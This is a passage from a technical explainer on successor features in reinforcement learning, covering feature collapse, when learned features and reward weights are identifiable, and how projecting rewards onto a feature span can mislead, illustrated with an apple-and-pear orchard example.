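The error may never affect the agent on a new task, because the agent enters the new weights into the network and uses a product that training did fit. The error matters when an old policy is evaluated on new weights, as in generalized policy improvement. Suppose the stored vectors are (2, −2) for the apple and (0, 1) for the pear, and the new weights are (4, 3). The apple appears to be worth 8 − 6 = 2 and the pear 3, so the agent picks the pear, although the apple is really worth 4. Di Ventura and colleagues accordingly describe the vector loss as particularly useful for evaluating policies on tasks other than their own.

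Forward-backward representations, a related method, learn the vectors F and B together, so they need the full vector loss. Touati and colleagues added a scalar loss as an extra term and saw only modest differences.

### Recovering the predictions from a gradient

Someone with an accurate Q-function for every z can still recover the true successor features, even if the network's own vectors are wrong. The best achievable value is the maximum over policies of ψ^π(s,a)·z. While one policy remains the best, its ψ^π stays fixed and the value is linear in z, with slope ψ^π. Hence, where the optimal policy is unique:

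∂Q*(s,a;z)/∂z = ψ^π*(s,a)

In the orchard world, the best value of walking is 0.9 times the larger of z₁ and z₂. At z = (2, 1), raising the first weight by 0.1 raises this value by 0.09, while raising the second by 0.1 doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore (0.9, 0), which is one apple discounted by one step.

The product rule shows why this works on the faulty network. Suppose the network's output for the apple is (1, 0) + (z₂, −z₁). Its product with z is then z₁ + z₂z₁ − z₁z₂ = z₁. The gradient of this product is (1, 0), which is correct, even though the network's output at z = (2, 1) is (2, −2).

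The result is older than successor features with learned vectors. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) needed the gradient of the optimal Q-function with respect to the reward parameters to adjust a reward function until its optimal policy matched an expert's behaviour. They proved that, except on a set of parameters of measure zero, this gradient solves a Bellman equation in which the derivative of the reward replaces the reward. When the reward is φ·z, its derivative with respect to z is φ, and the equation is the one for successor features.

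Economists call the underlying fact the envelope theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the maximum value has an ordinary derivative where the maximizer is unique, but can have a kink where there are several. In the orchard, the value of walking has such a kink at z = (1, 1), where the best policy switches from apples to pears. Raising either weight by 0.1 from that point raises the value by 0.09, but lowering either weight leaves it unchanged.

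The kinks disappear when the agent acts partly at random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a regularized version of the problem, the optimal value has a derivative at every reward function. The derivative in the direction of another reward equals the value of that reward under the current optimal policy. For an agent that receives a bonus for unpredictability and picks the apple 73% of the time, the gradient for walking is about (0.66, 0.24), the discounted chances of an apple and a pear.

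In practice, the method needs accurate values throughout a neighbourhood of z, and small errors in those values can have large slopes. An error of 0.01 × sin(100z₁) never changes a value by more than 0.01 but can change the gradient by 1. The gradient result therefore shows that an exact Q* contains the information about future fruit, but it gives no reason to trust the vector that a trained network outputs.

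### How features collapse

All of this assumes that φ already exists. An agent that learns from images has to learn φ too, and the Bellman equation for successor features can't determine which φ to learn, because every possible φ has successor features. If training adjusts both φ and ψ to fit that equation, it can satisfy it with trivial ones.

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*. Let φ be the same vector c₁ in every state and let ψ be the same vector c₂, with c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂. The error is then c₁ + γc₂ − c₂ = 0. With γ = 0.9, for example, φ = (1, 1) and ψ = (10, 10) everywhere give zero error if episodes never end. Where episodes end, as in the orchard, setting both φ and ψ to zero everywhere gives zero error. Such features can't distinguish an apple from a pear, so no weights can express a preference between them. Researchers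 call this collapse. In a simulated two-room world, Chua and colleagues saw the average cosine similarity between pairs of learned successor features approach 1.

Collapse can also be partial. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features to predict the next state's features. They held the prediction target fixed during each update, a standard precaution that stops training from reducing the error by moving the target. The features of different states still grew more alike during training, though without becoming constant, and this shrank the set of rewards they could express.

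The remedies add another objective to the training of φ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes an older method that trains φ both to predict rewards and to let a second network reconstruct the state. Jajoo and colleagues add a penalty that pushes C towards the identity matrix, and even a small penalty stopped the rise in similarity. Touati and colleagues note that forward-backward representations avoid total collapse without such a term, because the product of F and B has to match how often the agent will visit each state, and a product of zero would not match.

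### Learning everything from rewards

Chua and colleagues wanted to avoid collapse without these additions. Their agent learned from images with two losses:

reward loss: (r − φ·w)²

value loss: (r + γ max ψ̄(s′,a′,w)·w − ψ(s,a,w)·w)²

The maximum is over next actions a′. The reward loss adjusts only w, leaving φ fixed. The value loss trains ψ and an image encoder, whose output is scaled to length 1 and used as φ. Constant features no longer give a perfect score, because rewards and values differ between states. When the researchers let the reward loss change φ as well, learning got worse in a simulated building of four rooms. They attribute such failures to sparse rewards, which a network can predict quite well by shrinking φ towards zero.

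In grid worlds, three-dimensional rooms and simulated walking, the agent learned at least as well as the alternatives, which included agents with reconstruction and orthogonality penalties. Chua and colleagues also claim that their method "ultimately produces true SFs", equivalent to those from the vector loss, but the losses don't support this claim.

The value loss contains ψ only through its product with w, so its gradient with respect to ψ is a multiple of w. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* derives the same formula in its proof of Proposition 1 and describes it as the gradient of the vector loss projected onto w. This projection discards everything orthogonal to w, so minimizing the value loss does not always minimize the vector loss, although minimizing the vector loss does minimize the value loss if the rewards are correct. For example, with w = (2, 1), φ = (1, 0) and ψ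 = (2, −2) for picking an apple, the reward loss and the value loss are both zero, but the squared error of the vector loss is 1² + 2² = 5.

For any one task, the two losses fix the reward, φ·w, and the Q-value, ψ·w. They rule out constant features when rewards vary, but not features that only encode the reward. For example, if w = (2, 0), the feature vectors (1, 0) for an apple and (0.5, 0.87) for a pear have length 1 and give the correct rewards of 2 and 1, but the first feature is just half the reward. In the grid worlds and the rooms, each agent alternated between two tasks, far too few to determine every entry of the researchers' 256-dimensional vectors. Training still changes the unconstrained entries because all the entries share network parameters, but the losses don't move them towards correct predictions.

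Chua and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the successor representation, the table of expected future visits, from the learned ψ, and its error was consistently low. So ψ contained information about where the agent would go, but each entry may not have been the discounted sum of the corresponding entry of φ, because a flexible decoder can also extract visits from a scrambled version of those sums. Comparing ψ with φ + γP^πψ entry by entry would test directly whether the entries matched.

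Later methods have returned to losses that constrain the whole vector. Jajoo and colleagues learn φ first and then train ψ through its products with the features of many different states. If those features span all d dimensions, the products determine every entry of ψ, for the same reason that enough tasks do. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) train the features and the full vector of predictions together in *TD-JEPA*. They prove that in an idealized version, where the predictors are linear and always optimal for the current features, the matrix C stays constant during training, so features that start out independent can't collapse. Their practical algorithm still includes a penalty to keep the features independent.

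Across 65 tasks, this method matched or beat the best existing ones on average in each group of tests, and its advantage was clearest on images. The result doesn't settle whether vector or scalar losses are better, because the methods also learned their features differently. Collapse is also still a risk. Nikulski and colleagues, who worked with given features, list it as a problem for anyone who extends their method to learned features.

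## Which constraints narrow the choice of features and weights

Researchers can reduce this freedom by constraining the features, the tasks or the way the agent explores. The table lists the main constraints from strongest to weakest. Its last column shows which weight vectors could replace (2, 1) without changing any reward.

| Constraint | What remains free | What (2, 1) can become |
|---|---|---|
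| independent features, fixed in advance | nothing | only (2, 1) |
| eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues | the sign of each feature | one vector, up to the sign of each entry |
| sparse weights over varied tasks | the order and scale of the features | any vector with two nonzero entries |
| orthonormal features | rotations and reflections | any vector of the same length |
| recovery up to a linear map | every change of basis | any nonzero vector |

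### Features fixed in advance

If a researcher fixes the features in advance and they are linearly independent, only one weight vector fits the rewards. The difference between two vectors that both fit would be orthogonal to the features of every event, and for independent features only the zero vector is. Ollivier gives the usual formula for the weights:

w = C⁻¹ E[rφ]

If half the data are apple-pickings and half are pear-pickings, E[rφ] is (1, 0.5). Multiplying by the inverse of C = E[φφᵀ] doubles this, which gives the weights (2, 1). The weights are unique only if the features are linearly independent on the data. If the data contain no pears, C has no inverse and any weight on pears fits.

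The weights are also unique when the features are the rewards of named base tasks, but they then describe a new task only relative to those tasks. In general, the weights are unique only for the chosen features. A researcher who counts fruit and pears gets the weights (2, −1) with equal certainty, so the choice of features needs its own justification.

*Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) proposes features that describe things the agent can control separately. The method starts from k properties of the world, such as the horizontal position of an object, and divides the range of each into m bins. Each base feature is 1 when a particular property is in a particular bin and 0 otherwise, so it defines the task of bringing that property into that bin. The agent learns a policy for each of these km tasks and the successor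 features of each policy.

The properties are independently controllable if the best policy for changing one leaves the others unchanged on average. The other properties' features then keep their current values of 1 or 0, so their successor features are 1/(1 − γ) or 0 (10 or 0 when γ = 0.9), and the agent doesn't need to learn them. Grimm and colleagues prove that generalized policy improvement can then reach any combination of bins, one for each property. The weights are 1 on the chosen bins and 0 elsewhere, so the goals can be read directly from them.

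They tested this in a simulated room where an agent could drag two objects. The properties were the six coordinates of the agent and the objects. Each coordinate was divided into nine bins, so the agent needed 54 policies. By their count, these policies cover at least (9 + 1)⁶ tasks, or one million, because a task can specify any of the nine bins for a coordinate or ignore that coordinate. Within about 50,000 learning steps, the agent succeeded in most attempts at the test tasks, while a standard deep Q-learning agent typically needed more than 400,000.

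Rotated coordinates helped much less. The researchers rotated the coordinates before cutting them into bins, which changed the span. A bin of a rotated coordinate is a diagonal strip of the room, and no weighted sum of diagonal strips gives a vertical one. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a change of basis leaves all values the same.

The theorem does not show that only one set of features is independently controllable, and the experiments used the true coordinates instead of learned ones. Even with the true coordinates, the condition held only roughly, because the agent has to walk to an object before moving it, which changes the agent's own position.

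### Eigenvectors and orthonormal features

Features can also come from the state transitions under a reference policy. Suppose an agent picks a fruit at each step from an apple tree or a pear tree, and is at the other tree on the next step with probability 0.2. An eigenvector of this process is a function of the state whose expected value at the next step is a fixed multiple, called the eigenvalue, of its current value. The function that is 1 at both trees has eigenvalue 1. The function that is 1 at the apple tree and −1 at the pear tree has eigenvalue 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

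Many researchers use the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, Δ = I − γP^π, where π is the reference policy. Ollivier's definition adds the Laplacian of the same process run backwards in time, but in this example the two Laplacians are identical. The eigenvectors of Δ are the two functions above, and for γ = 0.9 their eigenvalues are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

Because these eigenvalues differ, anyone who computes eigenvectors with a mean square of 1 will find the same two functions, up to their signs. A reward of 2 for an apple and 1 for a pear is 1.5 times the first function plus 0.5 times the second, so the weights are (1.5, 0.5), with either sign on each entry. Checking a feature's value at the apple tree, if possible, reveals its sign. The first weight describes the agent's average liking for the two fruits and the second describes its preference for apples over pears, so neither describes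 its liking for pears alone. The features come from the reference policy's movements, so they would be the same for an agent that hated apples.

If the agent never changed trees, both eigenvalues would be 0.1, and rotating the two functions by any angle would also give eigenvectors. When two eigenvalues are close but not equal, small errors in the data can rotate the features by almost any angle.

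Rotations also remain possible if the only requirement is that the features be orthonormal, meaning that C is the identity matrix. A change of basis A turns the identity into AAᵀ, so A must satisfy AAᵀ = I, which only rotations and reflections do. The requirement rules out using fruit and pear counts as the two features, because they are correlated, and it fixes the length of the weight vector. With d features, a rotation still has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 4,950 for 100 features.

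When there are equal numbers of apples and pears, the counting features are orthonormal up to a common scale factor, which does not affect the comparison. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one gives the features (apples + pears)/√2 and (apples − pears)/√2. The weights (2, 1) become (3/√2, 1/√2), or about (2.12, 0.71).

Orthonormality also makes the weights depend on the data. If 90% of the events are apple-pickings, the rare pear feature needs a larger scale to reach a mean square of 1. The weights become about 1.90 for apples and 0.32 for pears, a ratio of 6 instead of 2, although the agent's rewards haven't changed.

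### Sparse weights across tasks

One way to choose among the rotations is to look for features that make most of the weights zero across several tasks. Sparsity is commonly measured by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is smaller when a vector of a given length has few nonzero entries.

| Training tasks | Sum with apples and pears | Sum after the 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 | 4.24 |
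| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 | 2.83 |

With the first pair of tasks, the measure selects the original features, apples and pears. If an agent is instead trained on the second pair, first to want all fruit and then to want apples and avoid pears, the measure selects the mixtures, with one feature for the total and one for the difference. The sum of squares is the same for both bases, because rotations leave it unchanged, so it can't be used to select one.

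Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove a theorem about when sparsity recovers the true features. They consider many prediction tasks whose labels depend on different weighted sums of the same hidden features. Rewards with some noise fit this description. The learner has to fit every task with one shared set of features, and no task may have more nonzero weights than it has in truth. With unlimited tasks and data, and continuous feature functions, the learned features then equal the true ones up to order and scale if five assumptions hold:

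- The distribution of the labels determines the weighted sum, as it does for Gaussian noise with a known variance.
- Some set of inputs has as many linearly independent feature vectors as there are features.
- The tasks include equally many linearly independent weight vectors.
- Among the tasks that use a given set of features, the probability that their weights satisfy any particular linear relation is zero.
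- For every feature, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others.

The first three assumptions are enough for recovery up to a change of basis, and the last two rule out mixtures. Suppose the weight on a learned feature combines the true weights on apples and pears. By the fourth assumption, the two contributions almost never cancel, so this weight is nonzero in every task that involves either fruit, and mixing can only add nonzero weights. By the fifth assumption, some task uses pears and ignores apples. If the learned weight for apples also included part of the true weight on pears, it would be an extra nonzero weight in that task, which would violate the limit on nonzero weights.

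The tasks (2, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy these assumptions. The tasks (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't, because each gives both fruits a nonzero weight, but the 45-degree turn changes them to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which satisfy the assumptions. The "true" features in the theorem are therefore whichever ones make the training tasks sparse, and an agent's designer can change these features by choosing other training tasks.

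The fourth assumption excludes some ordinary sets of tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example that amounts to adding plums to the orchard and training on (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). One invertible mixture turns these weights into (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Each task still has two nonzero weights, so counting them can't reveal the mixture. The fifth assumption is easier to meet. If each of six features matters to a random half of the tasks, their formula implies that 30 tasks satisfy it with more than 99% probability.

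Even when all five assumptions hold, each feature can be multiplied by any nonzero constant, including a negative one, if its weight is divided by the same constant. A zero weight still shows that a task ignores that feature, but the signs and sizes of the other weights can't be interpreted without inspecting the features.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on images of simple objects that varied in six ways, including colour, size and orientation. Each task's label was a random weighted sum of about half of these factors. With a suitable penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the learned features matched single factors well, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Independent component analysis, an older method that assumes independent factors, did much worse when the correlations were strong. Except at very strong penalties, all the methods recovered the factors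 up to a linear map, so they differed mainly in how much their features mixed the factors.

However, the strength of the penalty is hard to choose. The researchers point out that accuracy on new data can't guide the choice, because mixed and unmixed features can predict equally well. They could measure success only because they knew the true factors. Filos and colleagues also use a sparsity penalty in their method for inferring other agents' preferences.

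*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theorem to reward models, which learn to predict human ratings of an AI system's answers. Ng and colleagues treat each human rater as a task. They prove that, without the fifth assumption, one can recover the factors that all raters share, but only as a block. For example, if one rater rewards accuracy, clarity and length, and another rewards accuracy, clarity and flattery, the method could separate accuracy and clarity from length and flattery, but leave accuracy and clarity mixed with each other. Their experiments test a different case, in which the researchers can directly measure the unwanted factor.

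### Recovering the true state up to a linear map

An agent can also learn features without any rewards. In contrastive successor features, a method from 2024, the agent receives a random unit vector z, called a skill, and learns to behave differently for each skill. An encoder φ turns each observation o into a feature vector. A classifier predicts the skill from the change φ(o′) − φ(o) between consecutive observations, giving each skill a score of (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z. This score is also the policy's reward, so the base features are the changes in φ and the reward weights are the skill z.

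Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this method can recover the true state s of the environment up to a linear map. They make six assumptions:

- The skills have length 1, and every vector is a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, this takes three skills that do not lie on one line.
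- For a given skill, the change s′ − s in the true state has length 1 and clusters around z, with a density proportional to exp(κ z·(s′ − s)), where κ sets how tight the cluster is.
- Over all skills together, the changes are uniform over all directions.
- An ideal observer could infer the skill from the change.
- The classifier uses the inner product, and training reaches the best possible value of its loss.
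- Observations are a continuous function of the state and lose no information about it.

Comparing two skills shows why the result is linear. Let Δs be the true change, Δφ the learned one, and vᵢ the vector that the classifier uses to score skill zᵢ. If all skills are equally common, the best classifier reproduces the true odds between any two of them, so:

Δφ·(vᵢ − vⱼ) = κ Δs·(zᵢ − zⱼ)

The first assumption provides d linearly independent differences zᵢ − zⱼ. The resulting d equations give Δφ = AΔs for some invertible matrix A. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that φ(o) = As. This holds only up to a constant vector, since adding one to every φ(o) leaves Δφ the same, but the constant doesn't matter here because the base features are the changes Δφ.

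The assumptions are demanding. Taken literally, the fourth conflicts with the second, which gives every direction some probability under every skill. The paper's definition also allows a weaker reading, which only requires different skills to produce different distributions of changes. To defend the second and third assumptions, Reizinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the learned changes Δφ had roughly the required distributions, but the assumptions concern Δs. The orchard world clearly violates them, since a basket of fruit changes only by (1, 0) or (0, 1).

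They tested the theorem on simulated walking robots: a half-cheetah, an ant and a quadruped. They gave φ as many dimensions as the true state, fitted a linear map from φ(o) to s, and computed R², the share of the variance in s that the map explains. R² was high for all three robots when the encoder received the state directly. The changes Δφ also matched Δs well. When the encoder received images of the quadruped, R² remained high for the features but was only moderate for the changes.

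The tests with direct access to the state are easier than they may sound, since an encoder that copied its input would score perfectly. The researchers also added connections that carry information past some of the encoder's layers to help recovery. Still, the tests show that training didn't discard much of the state, though it could have.

In one further test with the ant, a small, fixed set of skills lowered both R² and the range of states the agent visited, as the theorem suggests. In another, giving φ fewer dimensions than the state also lowered R², but the agent still did well on new tasks, so good performance is weak evidence that an agent has recovered the state.

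Recovering the true state only up to an unknown linear map A is of limited use for reading weights, because A is a change of basis and the weights depend on the basis. If the true state counts the apples and pears in a basket and the learned features count total fruit and pears, R² is 1, but the weights (2, 1) on apples and pears become (2, −1) on total fruit and pears. The method does not single out an orientation for the features, because rotating the features and skills together leaves every inner product the same, and skills drawn uniformly from all directions remain uniform.

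The theorem does make the remaining problem smaller. If someone knows the true change in state for d linearly independent examples, they can solve for A and convert the weights back with w = Aᵀw′. In the basket example, this turns (2, −1) into (2, 1). Reizinger and colleagues could do this because they had the true state from a simulator.

### From mixtures to single variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to remove the mixing without such labels in world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Earlier work had proved that one such model recovers the true variables up to a rotation if those variables are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotation does not change this distribution, so no statistic of the learned variables alone can detect it. DSReg instead uses how the observations depend on the variables.

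If one sensor responds only to apples and another only to pears, there are two links between variables and sensors. Rotating the variables by 45 degrees makes each one affect both sensors, which gives four links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of sensors and the effects of different variables on a sensor do not cancel when the variables are mixed.

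The second condition matters even in simple cases. If one sensor measures the number of apples and another measures the total number of apples and pears, the two counts have three links to the sensors. Their sum and difference also have three, because the total depends only on the sum. The tie disappears if the second sensor instead responds to the number of pears plus the square of the number of apples, since the sum and difference then have four links and the counts still have three.

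In practice, DSReg estimates the links from data and minimizes the sum of their absolute values instead of the number of links. In tests with synthetic data, it recovered the individual variables almost perfectly when they affected different sets of sensors, even if one set contained the other, but variables that affected the same sensors stayed mixed. On models trained from images, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Predictions from the full set of variables were equally good throughout, because a rotation loses no information.

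Zheng and colleagues did not test DSReg on successor features. It applies to any representation that is a linear mixture of the true variables, so in principle it could be used after the method that Reizinger and colleagues studied. DSReg first rescales the learned variables to make them uncorrelated. This leaves only a rotation if the true variables are also uncorrelated, but the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot may well be correlated. If DSReg worked, the weights (2, 1) could change only in order or sign, with each weight in units set by how much its variable varies.

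### Several objectives at once

Fixing the features makes the weights unique for a single reward, but people often judge by several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be learned from an expert who compares two courses of action. The expert may prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because the objectives conflict. The features are known, and each objective has its own weights on them.

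In their model, the probabilities of the four answers depend only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences in the objectives. Suppose one basket of fruit scores 3 higher than another on taste and 1 lower on health. The differences (3, −1) have a sum of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The only other pair with the same sum and standard deviation is (−1, 3). So if the comparisons are varied enough and we know how strongly the expert reacts to conflict, we can recover two objectives up to their order.

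Without that knowledge, the size of the conflict is also unknown. An expert with a quarter of the spread who reacts to it four times as strongly would give the same answers. The differences (3, −1) would then become (1.5, 0.5), and the basket that was worse for health would seem better for it. The objectives still sum to 2, and Drago and colleagues prove that the comparisons always determine this sum.

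With three or more objectives, rotations are again possible even when the expert's reaction to conflict is known. The differences (2, 0, −2) and (1.15, 1.15, −2.31) both have a sum of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.63, although the first set describes a gain in one objective at the expense of another and the second describes two smaller gains and a larger loss. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish them, because a rotation that keeps the sum of the objectives fixed leaves the probabilities of all four answers unchanged.

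## What happens to rewards outside the span of the features

Often no weighted sum of the features matches the rewards exactly. For example, an agent might value an apple or a pear alone but not both together, and no weights on apples and pears can express that. The usual approach is to take the weighted sum closest to the reward, which is the reward's projection onto the span of the features. These weights are harder to interpret than exact ones because they depend on the data as well as the reward, and because very different rewards can have the same weights.

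### The closest reward in the span

"Closest" here means having the smallest mean squared error over some distribution of states and actions, such as the one in a dataset:

E[(r − φ·w)²]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives one equation per feature:

E[φ(r − φ·w)] = 0

The remainder r − φ·w is therefore orthogonal to every feature, meaning that its average product with each of them is zero. Since φ(φ·w) = φφᵀw, the equations become Cw = E[φr], where C = E[φφᵀ] as before. If C has an inverse, the weights are:

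w = C⁻¹E[φr]

This formula gave the exact weights (2, 1) in the orchard. Whenever the reward is φ·u for some weights u, E[φr] equals Cu and the formula returns u. As Ollivier (2025) points out in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, the distribution cancels out, so any data on which the features are linearly independent give the same weights. The distribution does not cancel for a reward outside the span, so the weights can depend on which data are used.

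Suppose the agent now chooses between baskets that hold nothing, an apple, a pear or both. A basket with exactly one fruit has a reward of 1, and an empty basket or one with both fruits has a reward of 0. The features still count apples and pears, so the basket with both has the features (1, 1). Both weights would have to be 1 to match the rewards for single fruits, but the basket with both would then have a reward of 2 instead of 0.

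If all four baskets are equally common in the data, half of them contain an apple, half contain a pear and a quarter contain both. C therefore has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. One basket in four contains an apple and earns a reward, and the same is true of pears, so E[φr] is (1/4, 1/4). The two weights are equal by symmetry, so w/2 + w/4 = 1/4, which gives w = 1/3. The table shows this fit and the fits for two other mixes of baskets.

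| Basket | True reward | Fit, equal frequencies | Fit, no double baskets | Fit, few pears on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| pear | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| both | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| weights | | (1/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) | (2/3, −1/3) |

If each kind of basket occurs equally often in the data, the double basket gets the highest predicted reward even though it is worthless. If double baskets never occur, the weights (1, 1) fit the data perfectly, and the prediction for a double basket is even further off.

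In the last column, 40% of the baskets hold an apple, 40% hold both fruits, 10% hold a pear and 10% are empty. The weight on pears is now negative, although a pear alone is worth as much as an apple alone. Pears in these data mostly appear in baskets that hold both fruits, which are worth nothing, and the fit can only account for that by lowering the weight on pears. Someone who read the weights as the agent's tastes would conclude that it dislikes pears, and would reach a different conclusion after collecting a different mix of baskets.

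### Different rewards with the same weights

Adding a function that is orthogonal to the features changes the reward but leaves E[φr], and hence the weights, as they were. With equal frequencies, one such function is 1 for an apple, 1 for a pear, −1 for both and 0 for nothing. Subtracting it from the basket reward gives a reward of 1 for the double basket alone. The two rewards are opposites as far as the double basket is concerned, yet they have the same weights:

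| Basket | Wants exactly one fruit | Wants only the pair | Likes every fruit equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| pear | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| weights | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

An agent that acts on these weights takes the double basket. This is the best choice if only the pair is rewarded, but it earns nothing if the reward is for exactly one fruit.

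Ollivier observes that with a fixed number of weights, some different rewards must get the same weights, so a designer can only choose which ones. Di Ventura and colleagues make a similar point about methods that encode the reward as a vector and learn the best Q-function for each vector directly, without splitting it into ψ and w. Rewards that share a vector also share a Q-function, which can't be accurate for all of them.

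Projecting is still the best choice under certain conditions. Suppose an agent faces random tasks in which the reward for each state is an independent Gaussian number (white noise), and it learns only the weights of the current task. Ollivier proves that the agent then does best on average by maximizing the mean of all the rewards with those weights, and that this mean is the projection. In the basket example, the average reward for a double basket is 2/3 over all the white-noise rewards with weights (1/3, 1/3).

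The result doesn't hold for every kind of task. If the agent knows that exactly one basket is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, and the baskets are equally frequent, then the four possible rewards have the weights (0, 0), (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3). These all differ, so the weights identify the valuable basket. The same weights can therefore leave the reward uncertain or determine it exactly, depending on what else is known about the possible rewards.

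It also matters whether the projection is part of the agent or only part of someone's description of it. Suppose a designer builds an agent on these two features and trains it with a reward for taking exactly one fruit. The resulting agent takes double baskets, because it behaves as if it earned 1/3 for every fruit. The weights (1/3, 1/3) therefore describe the agent correctly, but not what the designer wanted.

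An observer who fits the weights to another agent's rewards has the opposite problem. If that agent wants exactly one fruit, it will keep taking single fruits, and the weights will mispredict its choices. If each kind of basket appears equally often in the data, the observer can see that the fit is poor, because the projection accounts for only a third of the rewards' mean square. If the data contain no double baskets, the fit looks perfect, and the observer won't see the error until the agent turns down a double basket.

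### How much the error can cost

Let r̂ = φ·w be the reward the agent uses, and suppose it is within ε of the true reward r for every state and action. The earlier argument that limited the loss from reusing an old task's policy also works here, with r̂ as the old task's reward. For any one policy, the Q-functions for r and r̂ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an agent that follows the best policy for r̂ loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Di Ventura and colleagues prove this as part of a larger bound, which adds terms for errors in ψ and, if the agent relies on stored policies, for the distance between the new task and the nearest stored one.

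Suppose the agent takes one basket at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9. With the weights (1/3, 1/3), the largest error ε is 2/3. Always taking a single fruit is worth 10, but the agent estimates 3.33. Always taking double baskets is worth 0, but the agent estimates 6.67. Both estimates are off by 6.67, which is exactly the limit ε/(1 − γ). The agent therefore takes the double baskets and loses 10, not far below the limit of 13.3 on the loss.

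The bound depends on the largest error anywhere, whereas the projection minimizes the average error on the data. If double baskets never occur in the data, the average error is zero but ε is 2, and the limit on the loss rises to 40. Di Ventura and colleagues note that in a finite world the bound also holds with the Euclidean length of the error in place of ε. Least squares minimizes that length if the data cover all states and actions uniformly, but the bound becomes looser because the Euclidean length is never smaller than the largest error.

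### Reaching any goal on a ring

A large error doesn't always cost the agent anything. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n states, numbered from 0 to n − 1, on which the agent can step left or right. The reward is 1 at a goal state g and 0 elsewhere. With one feature for each state, the agent could represent every such goal exactly, but it would need n features. For finding the goal, two are enough:

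φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

Any weighted sum of these two features adds up to zero around the ring, while the goal reward adds up to 1, so the goal reward lies outside the span. If the data cover all states equally and n is at least 3, C has 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and E[φr] is φ(g)/n. The weights are therefore (2/n)φ(g), and the projection is:

r̂(s) = (2/n) cos(2π(s − g)/n)

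On a clock face with n = 12, the fitted reward is 1/6 at the goal, 0 a quarter of the way round and −1/6 on the opposite side. This fit is worse than the one for the baskets, since it accounts for only a sixth of the reward's mean square. The largest error is 5/6, so with γ = 0.9 the bound on the loss is 16.7, about three times the value of the best policy, which can visit the goal at most every second step.

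The actual loss is zero. The projection falls steadily with distance from the goal, so the best policy for it is to take the shorter way round, as it is for the true reward. On a grid with d dimensions, a sine and a cosine for each dimension are enough, so six features cover a million goals on a three-dimensional grid with 100 positions in each dimension.

The ring example works because each task has a single goal. If the agent earns 1 at both 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock, the contributions of the two goals to E[φr] cancel and the weights are (0, 0), which gives the agent no reason to go anywhere. If the fit were exact, zero weights would mean that the agent is indifferent to everything the features measure. Here the weights are zero even though the features measure position and the agent's reward depends entirely on position.

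Ordinary coordinates represent rewards much less well than sines and cosines do. If the features are the position (x, y) in a room, every reward in the span has the form ax + by, which is highest at a wall or in a corner. An agent that pursues such a reward will never stop at a goal in the middle.

### A benchmark of eleven methods

This problem showed up clearly when Touati and colleagues compared feature sets in 2023. They tested eleven methods for building zero-shot agents, which have to act well on a new reward without further learning or planning. Ten methods combined successor features with different ways of choosing the base features, and the eleventh was the forward-backward representation. The 13 tasks came from four simulated environments. One task was to reach any of 20 goals in a maze, and the others were to make a walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot move in particular ways,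 such as running, jumping or flipping.

The agents first trained on recorded movements without rewards. Most methods were trained separately on three datasets, each collected by a different exploration method. The agents then received each task as 10,000 examples of states and their rewards or, in the maze, as a stated goal. Each agent's score was its return divided by that of TD3, a standard algorithm trained on the same data with the true rewards.

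Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's return on average, and 85% on one of the datasets. Successor features with Laplacian eigenvectors came second with 74%. Only these two methods did well across all the tasks and datasets. The other methods were inconsistent, and some results were odd. For example, even the features of an untrained random network did well on the four-legged robot.

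In the maze, features failed when a network learned them by reconstructing the state or by predicting the next state or the agent's action. Touati and colleagues again explain this by pointing to the position (x, y), which was enough to meet these training objectives but, when used as the base features, can express only rewards of the form ax + by. The Laplacian features succeeded. On a simple grid, the main ones are the sines and cosines from the ring example.

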